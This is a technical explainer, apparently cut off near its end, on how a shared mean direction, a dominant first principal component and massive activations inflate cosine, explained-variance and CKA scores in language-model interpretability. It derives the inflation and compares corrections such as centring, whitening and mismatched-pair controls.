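# How shared dominant directions in activations inflate interpretability similarity scores

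## Activations and the scores used to compare them

A shared dominant direction is a direction along which most of a language model's internal vectors have a large component, or which accounts for most of their variance, whatever text the model is processing. Such directions matter to interpretability, the study of how neural networks work internally, because much of its evidence consists of scores for how similar two vectors are. Researchers use these scores to infer that two words have related meanings, or that an explanation has captured what a model was computing. A component common to every vector raises many of these scores, even for pairs with nothing else in common.

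### Activations and the residual stream

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, gives each token a starting vector (its embedding) and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes each token position as having a residual stream, a vector that every layer updates. Each layer reads from the stream through a linear map and adds its output back in, so at any depth the stream is the embedding plus everything the layers have added so far. An activation is a model's vector at one layer for one token position.

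*All Bark and No Bite* (Timkey and van Schijndel, 2021) studied a version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, with 12 layers and activations of 768 numbers. A paragraph of 100 tokens therefore produces 1,200 activations, not counting the embeddings. In large models, each activation can contain tens of thousands of numbers.

Because layers only add to the stream, whatever one layer writes stays there until a later layer cancels it. A large component that an early layer adds at every position can therefore persist for many layers. As Elhage and colleagues point out, the axes of the space are also arbitrary in principle, because rotating all the vectors, along with every matrix that reads or writes them, leaves the model's behavior exactly the same. So there is no general reason to expect any single coordinate to mean something on its own.

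A list of 768 numbers is unreadable on its own, so researchers interpret it mostly by comparing it with others. Timkey and van Schijndel list others' uses of cosine similarity and distance between word vectors: checking a model against human judgements of word similarity, tracking shifts in meaning, measuring social bias, following what fine-tuning changes, and grading generated text. Other comparisons cover whole layers or whole models. In *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) asked whether two networks of the same design, started from different random weights, end up with similar representations, and which layer of one corresponds to which layer of the other. More recent tools compress an activation and then rebuild it, and researchers compare the original vector with its reconstruction.

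### Cosine similarity and squared error

Take two activations $x$ and $y$ with $d$ coordinates each. Their dot product is $x\cdot y=\sum_{i=1}^{d} x_i y_i$, and the length, or norm, of $x$ is $\|x\|=\sqrt{x\cdot x}$. Cosine similarity divides the dot product by both lengths:

$$\cos(x,y)=\frac{x\cdot y}{\|x\|\,\|y\|}$$

Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones, regardless of their lengths. The dot product is a sum over coordinates, so the cosine is too, and Timkey and van Schijndel use this to calculate each coordinate's contribution, which is $x_i y_i/(\|x\|\|y\|)$ for coordinate $i$. A few coordinates with very large values can account for nearly the whole score. The average cosine over randomly chosen pairs is the usual measure of anisotropy, the property that activations point in similar directions. For vectors spread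 evenly around the origin, this average would be close to 0.

The other basic score is squared error. If $\hat x$ is an attempt to reproduce $x$, the squared error is $\|x-\hat x\|^2$, and the mean squared error (MSE) is its average over many activations. Some authors also divide by $d$. For vectors of length 1, squared error and cosine are interchangeable, because $\|x-y\|^2=2-2\cos(x,y)$.

### Mean, variance and explained variance

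Let $\mu=\mathbb{E}[x]$ be the average activation over some set of inputs. Its direction is the mean direction. The variance is the average squared distance from that mean, and it can take a second form, which *SynthSAEBench* (2026) uses:

$$V=\mathbb{E}\|x-\mu\|^2=\mathbb{E}\|x\|^2-\|\mu\|^2$$

The identity splits the average squared length of an activation into a part that is the same for every input, $\|\mu\|^2$, and a part that comes from differences between inputs, $V$.

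Activations may vary more along some directions than others. The first principal component, PC1, is the direction along which they vary most around their mean. It is the unit vector $v_1$ that maximizes $\mathbb{E}[(v_1\cdot(x-\mu))^2]$, and dividing that maximum by $V$ gives PC1's share of the variance, $w_1$. Each later component is the direction of greatest variance among those perpendicular to all the earlier ones. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, call the variance outside PC1 the content variance, although PC1 may also carry content.

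The mean direction and PC1 are easy to confuse. The mean is the average position of the activations relative to the origin, and PC1 is the direction in which they vary most around that mean. Activations can have a large mean and vary equally in all directions, or have a mean of zero and vary mostly along one.

For reconstructions, the standard score is the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) or its complement, the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

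$$\mathrm{FVU}=\frac{\mathbb{E}\|x-\hat x\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\|x-\mu\|^2},\qquad \mathrm{FVE}=1-\mathrm{FVU}$$

A perfect reconstruction has an FVU of 0, and always returning $\mu$ gives an FVU of 1. As *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026) notes, FVU exceeds 1 whenever the reconstructions are further off than the mean would be, and FVE is then negative.

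### The tools that produce the scores

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) rebuilds an activation $x$ as a sum of a few learned directions, called features. An encoder turns $x$ into a long list $z$ of mostly zeros, and a decoder computes $\hat x=Wz+b$, where the columns of $W$ are the feature directions. Training lowers $\|x-\hat x\|^2$ while keeping $z$ sparse. Some SAEs do this by penalising large entries of $z$, while the TopK design that Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) propose in *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* keeps only the $k$ largest. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) observe in *SAEBench* that most work on new SAE designs has judged them by how accurately they reconstruct activations at a given sparsity, a test they consider necessary but not sufficient.

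Like an SAE, a natural language autoencoder (NLA) encodes an activation and then reconstructs it, but its encoding is text. In the original design (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, 2026), one language model, the verbaliser, turns an activation into a short passage of English, and a second, the reconstructor, turns the passage back into an activation. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) describes the English as replacing the SAE's learned dictionary, so nobody has to label features afterwards. A good reconstruction counts as evidence that the passage was informative.

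A probe is a small model, usually a classifier, that learns to predict some property from activations. Belinkov (2021) reviews the method in *Probing Classifiers*. A linear probe computes $Wh+b$ from an activation $h$, which is a dot product plus a constant for each possible answer, and its score is typically accuracy. Google DeepMind uses probes to detect misuse of its Gemini models, drawing on the work of Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*.

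Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares two whole sets of activations, such as those of two models on the same inputs. Put one model's activations in a matrix $X$, one row per input, and the other's in $Y$, and subtract the average from every column. The linear form of CKA, from Kornblith and colleagues, is

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\|Y^\top X\|_F^2}{\|X^\top X\|_F\,\|Y^\top Y\|_F}$$

where $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. There is a more intuitive way to get the same number. For each model, make a table of the dot products between every pair of inputs, then take the cosine between the two tables. The models can therefore differ in width and in their choice of axes, since only the pattern of which inputs resemble which enters the score. CKA runs from 0 to 1, and the survey *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) counts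 it among the most widely used measures of its kind.

### Which scores subtract the mean

FVE and FVU measure error relative to the variance around the mean, and CKA subtracts each column's mean. Raw cosine leaves the mean in because it measures angles from the origin. *Ablating Archetypes* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026) compares this to viewing a distant galaxy, whose stars all lie at nearly the same angle from Earth, however far apart they are. Squared error divided by squared length, $\|x-\hat x\|^2/\|x\|^2$, also leaves the mean in. *The Geometric Wall* (Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues, 2026) uses this ratio to study how SAE error changes from layer to layer.

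The same name can refer to different scores. Zaher and colleagues call their ratio normalised mean squared error, and *Mind the Tail* (2026) uses that name for FVU. "Explained variance" also has several formulas. *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (2025) lists two versions among its SAE metrics and marks the older one as incorrect. *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses the variance of the error $x-\hat x$ where FVU uses the mean square, so adding the same vector to every reconstruction does not lower the score.

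Even "subtracting the mean" is ambiguous. Gao and colleagues preprocess each activation by subtracting the average of its own 768 or more coordinates from each coordinate. This removes the component along the direction whose entries are all equal, but generally leaves most of the mean activation $\mu$ in place. They do use $\mu$ when they report error, which they divide by a baseline computed from it.

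Work on NLAs reports the same quantity on two scales. The training reward in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) is the negative squared error between vectors rescaled to a common length. It is 0 for a perfect reconstruction, −2 for a perpendicular vector and −4 for an opposite one, so it equals $2\cos-2$, where $\cos$ is the raw cosine. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report FVE on activations of length 1. If the reconstructions also have length 1, the two scores rank them identically, but FVE is 0 when the reconstruction is the average activation rather than a perfect match.

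### Two portraits against one wall

Suppose a studio photographs people against the same bright wall, and each photograph is treated as a list of pixel brightnesses. The cosine between portraits of two different people will be high because most of the pixels show the wall, and their values are large and nearly equal in both pictures. Replacing one portrait with a portrait of anyone else barely changes the score. The score correctly measures how similar the pictures are, but it is useless for judging whether the faces are similar. Subtracting the average portrait from each picture removes the wall and leaves the differences between each face and the average face.

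If the studio lamp's brightness varies between sittings, subtracting the average no longer removes the background, because each wall is lighter or darker than average. The wall fills most of the frame, so the lamp's brightness accounts for most of the variance. Someone who copied the brightness correctly but pasted in an average face every time would earn a high FVE. The wall corresponds to the mean and the lamp to PC1, and a set of activations can have both a large mean and a dominant PC1.

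Interpreting a high similarity score therefore requires knowing how much of it would remain if the input were swapped for another. The part that remains reflects what is true of the whole set of activations. The rest reflects instance-specific information, which is what a reconstruction or explanation conveys about one activation beyond what holds for all of them.

### Corrections and controls

One family of remedies changes the vectors before scoring. Centring subtracts the mean activation from every vector. Brzozowski and Chung argue that this alone makes cosine a valid measure of how far SAE dictionaries agree. Centring does remove the constant offset that activations share, but it leaves any dominant direction along which they vary. It also depends on which texts supplied the mean, since activations on computer code and on Wikipedia articles may have different means.

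Standardising also divides each centred coordinate by its standard deviation, so that every coordinate varies by the same amount. Timkey and van Schijndel recommend it for handling rogue dimensions, which are single coordinates with such an extreme mean or variance that they dominate cosine or distance. Brzozowski and Chung object that rescaling each coordinate gives special status to axes that are arbitrary in the residual stream. How much this objection matters depends on where the dominant direction lies. Standardising shrinks a direction that coincides with one coordinate, but barely affects one spread evenly across hundreds of coordinates, because those coordinates already vary by similar amounts.

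Whitening also removes the correlations between coordinates, so all directions have equal variance and PC1 counts no more than any other. It multiplies the centred $X$ by $(X^\top X)^{-1/2}$, up to a constant. Canonical correlation analysis, an older way of comparing representations, whitens implicitly. Kornblith and colleagues criticise this step because they consider the relative size of directions informative. Whitening shrinks the strongest directions and enlarges the weakest, including noise.

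The alternative is to leave the vectors unchanged and compare the result with the mean baseline, which is the score of a predictor that always returns the average activation. On FVE, this baseline is zero by definition. For a raw cosine, or an error divided by squared length, researchers have to calculate the baseline separately and report it next to the result.

The mismatched-pair control, or shuffled-pair control, carries out the swap directly. It scores each reconstruction or explanation against the activation of a different input. Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, takes the average cosine over such mismatched pairs as a floor and rescales the score accordingly:

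$$\tilde r=\frac{\cos(\hat x,x)-\text{floor}}{1-\text{floor}}$$

The result is 0 at chance level and 1 for a perfect reconstruction. The floor can differ from the mean baseline because a constant predictor gives the same output for every input, while the mismatched-pair control keeps the tool's own varied outputs and breaks only their link to the input.

The floor also depends on how the experimenter picks the mismatched partner. If the experimenter draws partners at random from a large body of text, a tool that has picked up only a passage's topic, or a token's position in it, will score above the floor. Using partners with the same topic and position raises the floor, so a tool has to pick up something more specific to the input to score above it.

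## How a score rises without information about the input: the derivations

An activation $x$ is the sum of the average activation $\mu$ and a deviation $e$ that is specific to the input:

$$x=\mu+e$$

The deviations average to zero over the whole set, and their average squared length is the variance $V$. The ratio of $\|\mu\|^2$ to $V$ determines how high a raw cosine will be when a tool has extracted nothing from the input.

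### Cosine between unrelated activations

Let $y=\mu+e'$ be the activation for an unrelated input. Multiplying out the dot product gives

$$x\cdot y=\|\mu\|^2+\mu\cdot e+\mu\cdot e'+e\cdot e'$$

The last three terms average to zero, because the deviations do and because $e$ and $e'$ are independent. Each activation has an average squared length of $\|\mu\|^2+V$. As long as lengths do not vary much between activations, dividing the first average by the second gives a good approximation:

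$$\mathbb{E}[\cos(x,y)]\approx\frac{\|\mu\|^2}{\|\mu\|^2+V}$$

If $\|\mu\|^2=9$ and $V=1$, two unrelated activations have an average cosine of 0.90. The examples below keep these two values unless they give others.

In *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers*, Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024) tested whether the average cosine and the length of the mean activation rise and fall together across the layers of trained models. The two do so in several models, but the correlation was not significant in GPT-2 or in the speech models HuBERT and Whisper-base. These exceptions are compatible with the formula, because the average cosine depends on the ratio of $\|\mu\|^2$ to $V$. If a layer doubles the length of the mean and of every deviation, the average cosine does not change.

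Averaging over tokens makes the effect stronger. Researchers often represent a sentence by the mean of its token vectors, and averaging $n$ independent vectors divides the variance by $n$ while leaving $\mu$ untouched. *Mean-Pooled Cosine Similarity is Not Length-Invariant* (2026) derives the expected cosine between an average of $k$ vectors and an average of $n$ others, which in the notation used here is

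$$\mathbb{E}[\cos(\bar x,\bar y)]\approx\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+\dfrac{V}{k\|\mu\|^2}}\;\sqrt{1+\dfrac{V}{n\|\mu\|^2}}}$$

With $k=n=1$, this reduces to the random-pair formula. With ten tokens in each sentence, the cosine of two unrelated sentences rises from 0.90 to 0.989, and longer sentences raise it further. Tokens in a real sentence are not independent, so the actual increase should be slower.

A single token can have the same effect if its vector is large enough. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) reports that cosines found during debugging were about 1.000 for essentially any pair of words, including random pairs. The activations had been averaged over all tokens in models that read from left to right, and one early token dominated every average whatever the words were. The paper's later averages leave out the first position.

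### A constant guess and a partial reconstruction

If $n$ grows without limit in the pooling formula, the second average becomes $\mu$ itself. With $k=1$, what remains is the cosine between a typical activation and the mean:

$$\cos(\mu,x)\approx\frac{\|\mu\|}{\sqrt{\|\mu\|^2+V}}$$

This is the square root of the random-pair value, so in the example it is $\sqrt{0.90}\approx0.949$. A predictor that ignores its input and always returns $\mu$ therefore gets a higher cosine than a real activation picked at random. The real activation scores lower because it includes its own deviation from $\mu$, which is wrong for this input.

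Now suppose a tool does capture something. Split the deviation into a part $p$ that the tool recovers and a perpendicular remainder that it misses, and let $p$ hold a fraction $f$ of the variance. The reconstruction is $\hat x=\mu+p$, and its dot product with $x$ averages $\|\mu\|^2+fV$, which is also its own average squared length. Its cosine is then

$$\cos(\hat x,x)\approx\sqrt{\frac{\|\mu\|^2+fV}{\|\mu\|^2+V}}$$

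A tool that recovers a quarter of the variance scores $\sqrt{9.25/10}\approx0.962$. That is 0.013 above the constant guess, a difference many readers would put down to noise, even though FVE has risen from 0 to 0.25. All scores between no information and a perfect copy fall within the top 0.051 of the cosine scale. Centring both vectors first widens this range, because the score becomes the cosine between $p$ and $e$, which is $\sqrt f$, or 0.5 for this tool.

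On FVE, the gap between the constant guess and the random real activation is much wider. The mean scores 0 by definition. Using $y$ as the reconstruction of $x$ produces the error $e-e'$, and since the two deviations are independent, its average squared length is $2V$. So

$$\mathrm{FVE}=1-\frac{2V}{V}=-1$$

Whether a tool looks useful can therefore depend on the baseline. A tool with an FVE of −0.3 scores 0.7 higher than a randomly chosen activation, but a researcher would do better to use the average activation.

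An output can have a negative FVE and still be related to the input. Suppose we take the tool that recovers a quarter of the variance and add random noise with half the variance of the activations. Its squared error is $0.75V$ for the part it misses plus $0.5V$ for the noise, so its FVE is −0.25. Scored against the activation of a different input, the same outputs get −0.75. The gap between matched and mismatched pairs is 0.5, the same as before the noise (0.25 against −0.25), because the noise adds the same error to both. In general the gap is $2f$, twice the fraction of variance that the tool recovers. The mismatched-pair control can therefore detect that a reconstruction depends on the right input, while the comparison with the mean shows whether the reconstruction is a useful substitute for the activation.

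### Activations of length 1

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues scale every activation to length 1 before they train and score their natural language autoencoders. In that setting the mean of the activations is always shorter than 1, unless they all point the same way, because the components on which they disagree cancel out. Call its length $r$. The average squared error of any constant guess $c$ is

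$$\mathbb{E}\|x-c\|^2=1-2\,c\cdot\mu+\|c\|^2$$

The mean squared error is smallest when $c=\mu$, where it equals $1-r^2$. Stretching the mean to length 1, so that the guess looks like a real activation, gives $c=\mu/r$ and raises the error by $(1-r)^2$, to $2-2r$. Both guesses point in the same direction, so they have the same cosine score. The shorter guess has a lower squared error because a long guess that points in a slightly wrong direction ends up further from its target.

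For vectors of length 1, the average cosine of independent random pairs is exactly $r^2$, and the stretched mean has an FVE of $-(1-r)/(1+r)$. If the average cosine is 0.90, then $r\approx0.949$ and the FVE is −0.026, which hardly matters. The effect becomes important when activations are less similar. At $r=0.5$, where the average cosine is only 0.25, the FVE is −0.33.

The same arithmetic converts between the two scores for any tool whose reconstructions also have length 1. If their average cosine with the true activations is $\bar c$, then

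$$\mathrm{FVE}=1-\frac{2(1-\bar c)}{1-r^2}$$

With $r^2=0.90$, a cosine of 0.95 corresponds to an FVE of zero and a cosine of 0.975 to an FVE of 0.5. Readers also need $r$ to make this conversion, so they can't do it if a paper gives only cosines. The length convention also affects comparisons between a tool and a constant. If the tool must return vectors of length 1 and the baseline is the shorter mean, the baseline has a small advantage unrelated to information about the input.

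### When one direction holds most of the variance

A large mean does not affect FVE, because the denominator of FVE contains only variation around the mean. But FVE sums squared errors over all directions, so a direction with most of the variance gets most of the weight.

Let $\varepsilon=x-\hat x$ be the reconstruction error. Split it into its component along PC1, $v_1\cdot\varepsilon$, and the perpendicular remainder $\varepsilon_\perp$. By Pythagoras, the squared lengths add up to $\|\varepsilon\|^2$. PC1 accounts for $w_1V$ of the variance and the other directions for $(1-w_1)V$, so dividing each part of the error by its own variance gives

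$$\mathrm{FVU}_{\text{total}}=w_1\underbrace{\frac{\mathbb{E}(v_1\cdot\varepsilon)^2}{w_1V}}_{\mathrm{FVU}_{\mathrm{PC1}}}+(1-w_1)\underbrace{\frac{\mathbb{E}\|\varepsilon_\perp\|^2}{(1-w_1)V}}_{\mathrm{FVU}_{\text{content}}}$$

Delisle and Tan use this identity to separate the error on PC1 from the error on the content variance. Suppose PC1 holds 97% of the variance and a tool reproduces it perfectly but leaves 40% of the content variance unexplained. The reported FVU is $0.03\times0.40=0.012$, so the tool explains 98.8% of the total variance. A tool that reproduced PC1 perfectly and returned the average for everything else would explain 97%.

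When the error on PC1 is negligible, the reported figure understates the content error by a factor of

$$\frac{\mathrm{FVU}_{\text{content}}}{\mathrm{FVU}_{\text{total}}}\approx\frac{1}{1-w_1}$$

which Delisle and Tan call the dominance factor and find accurate to within 0.2% for the sparse autoencoders they trained. It is 10 when PC1 holds 90% of the variance, 33 at 97% and 1,000 at 99.9%. Without the assumption about PC1, the factor gives only an upper limit. A total FVU of 1.2% at $w_1=0.97$ is also what a tool would get if it reproduced the content perfectly and made a 1.24% error on PC1. Nobody can tell these two tools apart from the total, so the content score needs its own calculation.

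Centring does not change the spread along PC1, and an ordinary mismatched-pair control does not detect the problem either. The tool that returns only the mean and the correct PC1 component has an FVE of 0.97 on matched pairs. On mismatched pairs, its errors along PC1 have twice the variance of PC1, so the FVE falls to −0.97. The tool therefore passes the control easily, and in a sense it should, because it reports one correct number about each input. Whether that number is useful depends on what it encodes. If it only separates the first token from all the others, the tool conveys only whether the token is first.

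### Why the average cosine after centring is uninformative

One might hope to detect a dominant direction by centring the activations and checking whether random pairs still have a high average cosine. This fails for a purely arithmetical reason, which *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden* (2026) sets out as a lemma. Take $K$ vectors and subtract their mean from each. The centred vectors $\tilde v_k$ now sum to zero, so the squared length of their sum is zero as well:

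$$0=\Big\|\sum_k\tilde v_k\Big\|^2=\sum_k\|\tilde v_k\|^2+\sum_{j\neq k}\tilde v_j\cdot\tilde v_k$$

The dot products between different vectors must therefore cancel the squared lengths exactly. If the $K$ centred vectors all have the same length, their average pairwise cosine is $-1/(K-1)$ however they are arranged, or −0.01 for 101 vectors. The paper concludes that an earlier report by the same authors treated this identity as evidence of learned structure, and it withdraws that evidence. It recommends looking at how widely the individual cosines vary.

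The identity also affects how to interpret a result from Brzozowski and Chung, who grouped activations into clusters and compared the cluster centres. After centring, the average cosine between centres fell from 0.362 to 0.002 in Pythia-160m, a small language model, and from 0.298 to −0.001 in DINOv2, a vision model. The drop is a fair measure of how much the mean had inflated the cosine. They also correctly describe the near-zero values as consistent with centres spread evenly in all directions, but nearly any other arrangement of centres with similar lengths would give much the same value.

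*IsoScore* (Rudman, Gillman and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with three clouds of points in a plane, each with a mean of zero. The two directions have equal variance in the first cloud, while one direction has 3 times the variance of the other in the second and 75 times in the third. Measured by average cosine, all three are perfectly even, although PC1 holds almost 99% of the variance in the third. Most of the individual cosines in that cloud are close to 1 or −1, and they cancel in the average. *The Shape of Learning* (2023) uses "anisotropy" for PC1's share of the centred variance, which does distinguish the clouds, and compares it with the average cosine for some models. Two papers that report anisotropy can therefore be reporting different quantities. Centring usually brings the average cosine close to zero, but it leaves PC1's share of the variance unchanged.

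*Stable Anisotropic Regularization* (2023) goes further and states that the average cosine of zero-mean data is 0 regardless of the shape of the distribution. This can be false when the vectors' lengths differ a lot. For example, if 99 points lie at −1 on a line and one lies at 99, their mean is zero, but 98% of the pairs have a cosine of 1 and the average over all pairs is 0.96.

Massive activations can produce this pattern because a few tokens with enormous values shift the mean, and subtracting it then displaces all the ordinary tokens in the opposite direction. Suppose 1% of tokens share one very large value, the other 99% have zero there, and this difference accounts for a PC1 with 97% of the total variance $V$. Subtracting the mean moves each ordinary token along PC1 to a squared distance of $0.97V\times0.01/0.99\approx0.0098V$ from the origin. The ordinary tokens' content variance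 is $0.03V$, so two unrelated ones have a centred cosine of about $0.0098/(0.0098+0.03)\approx0.25$, all of it from the outliers' effect on the mean. Computing the mean without the outliers avoids this.

### Constant coordinates and variable ones

A single rogue dimension can raise every cosine, or it can determine which pairs look similar. Timkey and van Schijndel distinguish these effects by checking whether the dimension's contribution to cosine is large on average or varies a lot from pair to pair.

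Suppose first that one coordinate equals 3 in every activation, while the remaining coordinates form a vector of length 1. If $c$ is the cosine between the remaining parts of two activations, the cosine of the full vectors is

$$\frac{9+c}{10}=0.9+0.1c$$

All the scores now lie between 0.8 and 1, but they are in the same order as $c$, so a search for the most similar word returns the same word as before. If the remaining parts differ in length, the order can change somewhat. For a very large constant, ranking by cosine becomes the same as ranking by the straight-line distance between the remaining parts, so the other coordinates still determine the result. But the constant makes the absolute value meaningless, so a cosine of 0.93 no longer indicates close similarity.

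Next, let the coordinate be 3 for half the activations and −3 for the other half. The full cosine is $0.9+0.1c$ when the signs agree and $-0.9+0.1c$ when they differ. Every pair with matching signs therefore scores at least 0.8, and every other pair scores at most −0.8. The average over random pairs is still close to zero, so the usual test for anisotropy does not detect this. One coordinate alone determines whether two activations count as similar, and the rest of the vector only affects how pairs rank within each group.

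To find out which case applies, Timkey and van Schijndel delete the coordinates that contribute most to the average cosine, recompute the cosines, and correlate them with the originals. The squared correlation is 1 in the constant example and at most about 0.01 in the example with two signs. Coordinates in real models can have both a large mean and a large variance. Centring then corrects only the inflated average, while standardising also reduces the coordinate's influence on the ranking.

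### Differences between groups of inputs

Even with no rogue dimension and no dominant PC1, a tool can earn a respectable FVE from very general knowledge. Suppose the inputs fall into topics, and let $\mu_t$ be the average activation for topic $t$. An activation is then the overall mean, plus the offset of its topic, plus whatever is particular to it within the topic:

$$x=\mu+(\mu_t-\mu)+(x-\mu_t)$$

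The last two terms are uncorrelated, so the variance splits into a part between topics and a part within them. If 40% of the variance is between topics, a tool that identifies the topic and returns $\mu_t$ has an FVE of 0.40. The explanation "this is a legal contract" could reach that score without mentioning any of the contract's clauses.

Subtracting one overall mean does not correct this. *Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors* (2026) proves a parallel result for vectors that describe models by the probabilities they assign to responses. Subtracting the overall mean removes a common offset. Subtracting a separate mean for each prompt also removes the differences between prompts, so the remaining quantity can only get smaller. *Measuring Collective Semantic Change in Populations of Language Model Agents* (2026) gives an example with text embeddings,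 tracking their averages over two months. Subtracting the two-month average lowered the cosine between successive periods from about 0.96 to between 0.36 and 0.39, but some similarity persisted even between periods far apart. The paper suggests that April and May may have had slightly different centres, a difference that subtracting a single average cannot remove.

Random mismatching also fails to detect this problem. With many topics, a random partner usually comes from a different topic, so the topic-only tool gets a centred cosine of $\sqrt{0.40}\approx0.63$ on matched pairs and about 0 on mismatched ones. If the partners come from the same topic instead, the tool scores equally well on both, because it returns the same $\mu_t$ for every input in that topic.

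The same correction works for FVE. If a fraction $b$ of the variance lies between groups, the score relative to the group mean is

$$\mathrm{FVE}_{\text{within}}=\frac{\mathrm{FVE}-b}{1-b}$$

In this example, a tool with an overall FVE of 0.55 would have a within-topic FVE of 0.25. The groups could also be token positions or prompt templates (fixed wordings into which experimenters insert a name or a number), since each of these has its own average activation. In a data set built from a few templates, $b$ may be close to 1, and the only variation of interest may be in the small remainder.

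Group means have to come from data other than the activations being tested. Otherwise, each activation in a group of $n$ contributes $1/n$ of the mean used to predict it, and even random group labels would give an FVE of about $1/n$, or 0.25 for groups of four.

How closely the partner should match the input depends on the claim being tested. Dingeto used a control for a probe that was meant to measure chance performance by scoring predictions against activations from a different document. The first version shifted the data by one row and scored 0.163, well above chance, because neighbouring rows often came from two positions in the same document. Shifting by half the data set brought the score back to chance. The one-row shift was the wrong way to measure chance, but testing a claim that a tool reads the particular sentence, and not just the document's subject, would need partners from the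 same document. The tool would then have to score above a baseline like 0.163.

### Rescaling a cosine against a floor

Dingeto's rescaled score, which expresses a cosine as a fraction of the distance from a floor to a perfect match, works only if the floor comes from the tool's own reconstructions, paired with the wrong activations. It is tempting to use the average cosine between random pairs of real activations instead, since that figure is often available already as the model's anisotropy. In the running example it is 0.90, and the constant guess, with its raw cosine of 0.949, would then score

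$$\frac{0.949-0.90}{1-0.90}\approx0.49$$

A predictor that gives the same output for every input would appear to be halfway to a perfect score. With the correct floor it scores 0, because a constant output has the same average cosine with the wrong activations as with the right ones.

The difference arises because reconstructions usually vary less than the activations do. For the reconstruction $\mu+p$, the average cosine with a wrong activation is

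$$\text{floor}\approx\frac{\|\mu\|^2}{\sqrt{(\|\mu\|^2+fV)(\|\mu\|^2+V)}}$$

The correct floor equals the random-pair value only when $f=1$, and it rises to 0.949 as $f$ falls to 0. A floor taken from raw pairs therefore gives the most undeserved credit to the tools that recover the least variance. For the tool that recovers a quarter of the variance, the correct floor is 0.936.

| What the tool returns | Raw cosine | FVE | Rescaled, floor from pairs of real activations | Rescaled, floor from mismatched reconstructions |
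|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another input's activation | 0.900 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| The mean | 0.949 | 0 | 0.49 | 0 |
| The mean plus a quarter of the variance | 0.962 | 0.25 | 0.62 | 0.40 |
| An exact copy | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Even with the correct floor, the rescaled cosine differs from the fraction of variance recovered, $f$. When the mean is large, the rescaled cosine is roughly $2f/(1+f)$, which gives 0.40 for a tool that recovers a quarter of the variance. If the researcher centres the vectors first, the floor is close to zero (Dingeto measured −0.001 on a released natural language autoencoder) and the score is about $\sqrt f$, or 0.50 for the same tool. Three papers could therefore report the same reconstructions as 0.25, 0.40 and 0.50, depending on which measure each uses.

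Rescaling a raw cosine also magnifies noise. With a floor of 0.949, the denominator is 0.051, so an uncertainty of 0.005 in the raw cosine becomes about 0.1 in the rescaled score. Centring first keeps the denominator near 1, so rescaling adds little noise.

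## Measurements of shared directions in trained models

How much a shared component inflates a score depends on the component's size, which researchers have to measure in real models. The natural baseline is an average cosine of 0, the value for vectors spread evenly in all directions. In $d$ dimensions, the cosines of random pairs of such vectors have a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt d$, which is 0.036 for the 768 coordinates of the smallest GPT-2 and 0.016 for the 4,096 coordinates of Meta's 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. Nearly all random pairs are therefore close to perpendicular, and even a cosine of 0.2 would be extremely unlikely.

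### The first measurements

Trained models are far from this reference point. Ethayarajh (2019), in *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, compared GPT-2 with BERT, a transformer that reads text in both directions, and ELMo, an older model built from recurrent networks. For each layer, Ethayarajh randomly sampled 1,000 word occurrences from sentence-similarity benchmarks and averaged the cosines between their activations.

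In GPT-2, the average was roughly 0.6 in layers 2 to 8, then rose steeply to almost 1 in layer 12. BERT and ELMo were also generally more anisotropic in their upper layers, although BERT's second-to-last layer had a higher average than its last. The only isotropic layer was ELMo's input layer, which encodes a word's spelling but not its context.

A tool that always returned the mean direction would score about $\sqrt{0.6}\approx0.77$ in the middle of GPT-2 and nearly 1 at the end, because this constant guess scores the square root of the average similarity between random pairs.

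Ethayarajh corrected for this by subtracting the average similarity of random word pairs in the same layer from every similarity score. The correction can reverse a conclusion. If two random words have an average cosine of 0.99, then two occurrences of the same word with a cosine of 0.95 are less similar than an average random pair. In GPT-2, words from the same sentence were no more similar than randomly chosen words after the correction.

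### A huge value at one token

Timkey and van Schijndel later traced most of these high averages to a few rogue dimensions. Massive activations are a separate phenomenon, but papers have used inconsistent names for the two. *Massive Spikes in LLMs are Bias Vectors* (2026) lists four pairs of terms that different papers use to distinguish moderately large coordinates that occur at every token from extreme values that occur at only a few.

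The extreme values hardly affect the average cosine, which doesn't depend on vector length and weights every token equally. Suppose the ordinary tokens have an average cosine of 0.600, and one token in every 100 is perpendicular to them. Including the perpendicular tokens lowers the average to 0.588. But variance weights each token by its squared distance from the mean, so a single token with a long enough activation vector can determine PC1.

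In *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) measured the length of the first token's activation as six models processed 7,500 grade-school maths problems. The models included Llama 3 8B and two sizes of Pythia, a family of open models. Within the first few layers, the length jumped by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000. The jump came at the same layer whatever the prompt, and the results were similar on code, web text and harder maths. Models with 70 to 120 billion parameters showed the same pattern, but were tested on only a single prompt.

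They also prove what such a token does to the geometry. Put the activations for one text in the rows of a matrix, without subtracting the mean. Let $M$ be the squared length of the first row and $R$ the total squared length of all the others. The share $p_1$ of the total squared length that lies along the strongest direction then satisfies

$$p_1\ge\frac{M+\alpha R}{M+R}$$

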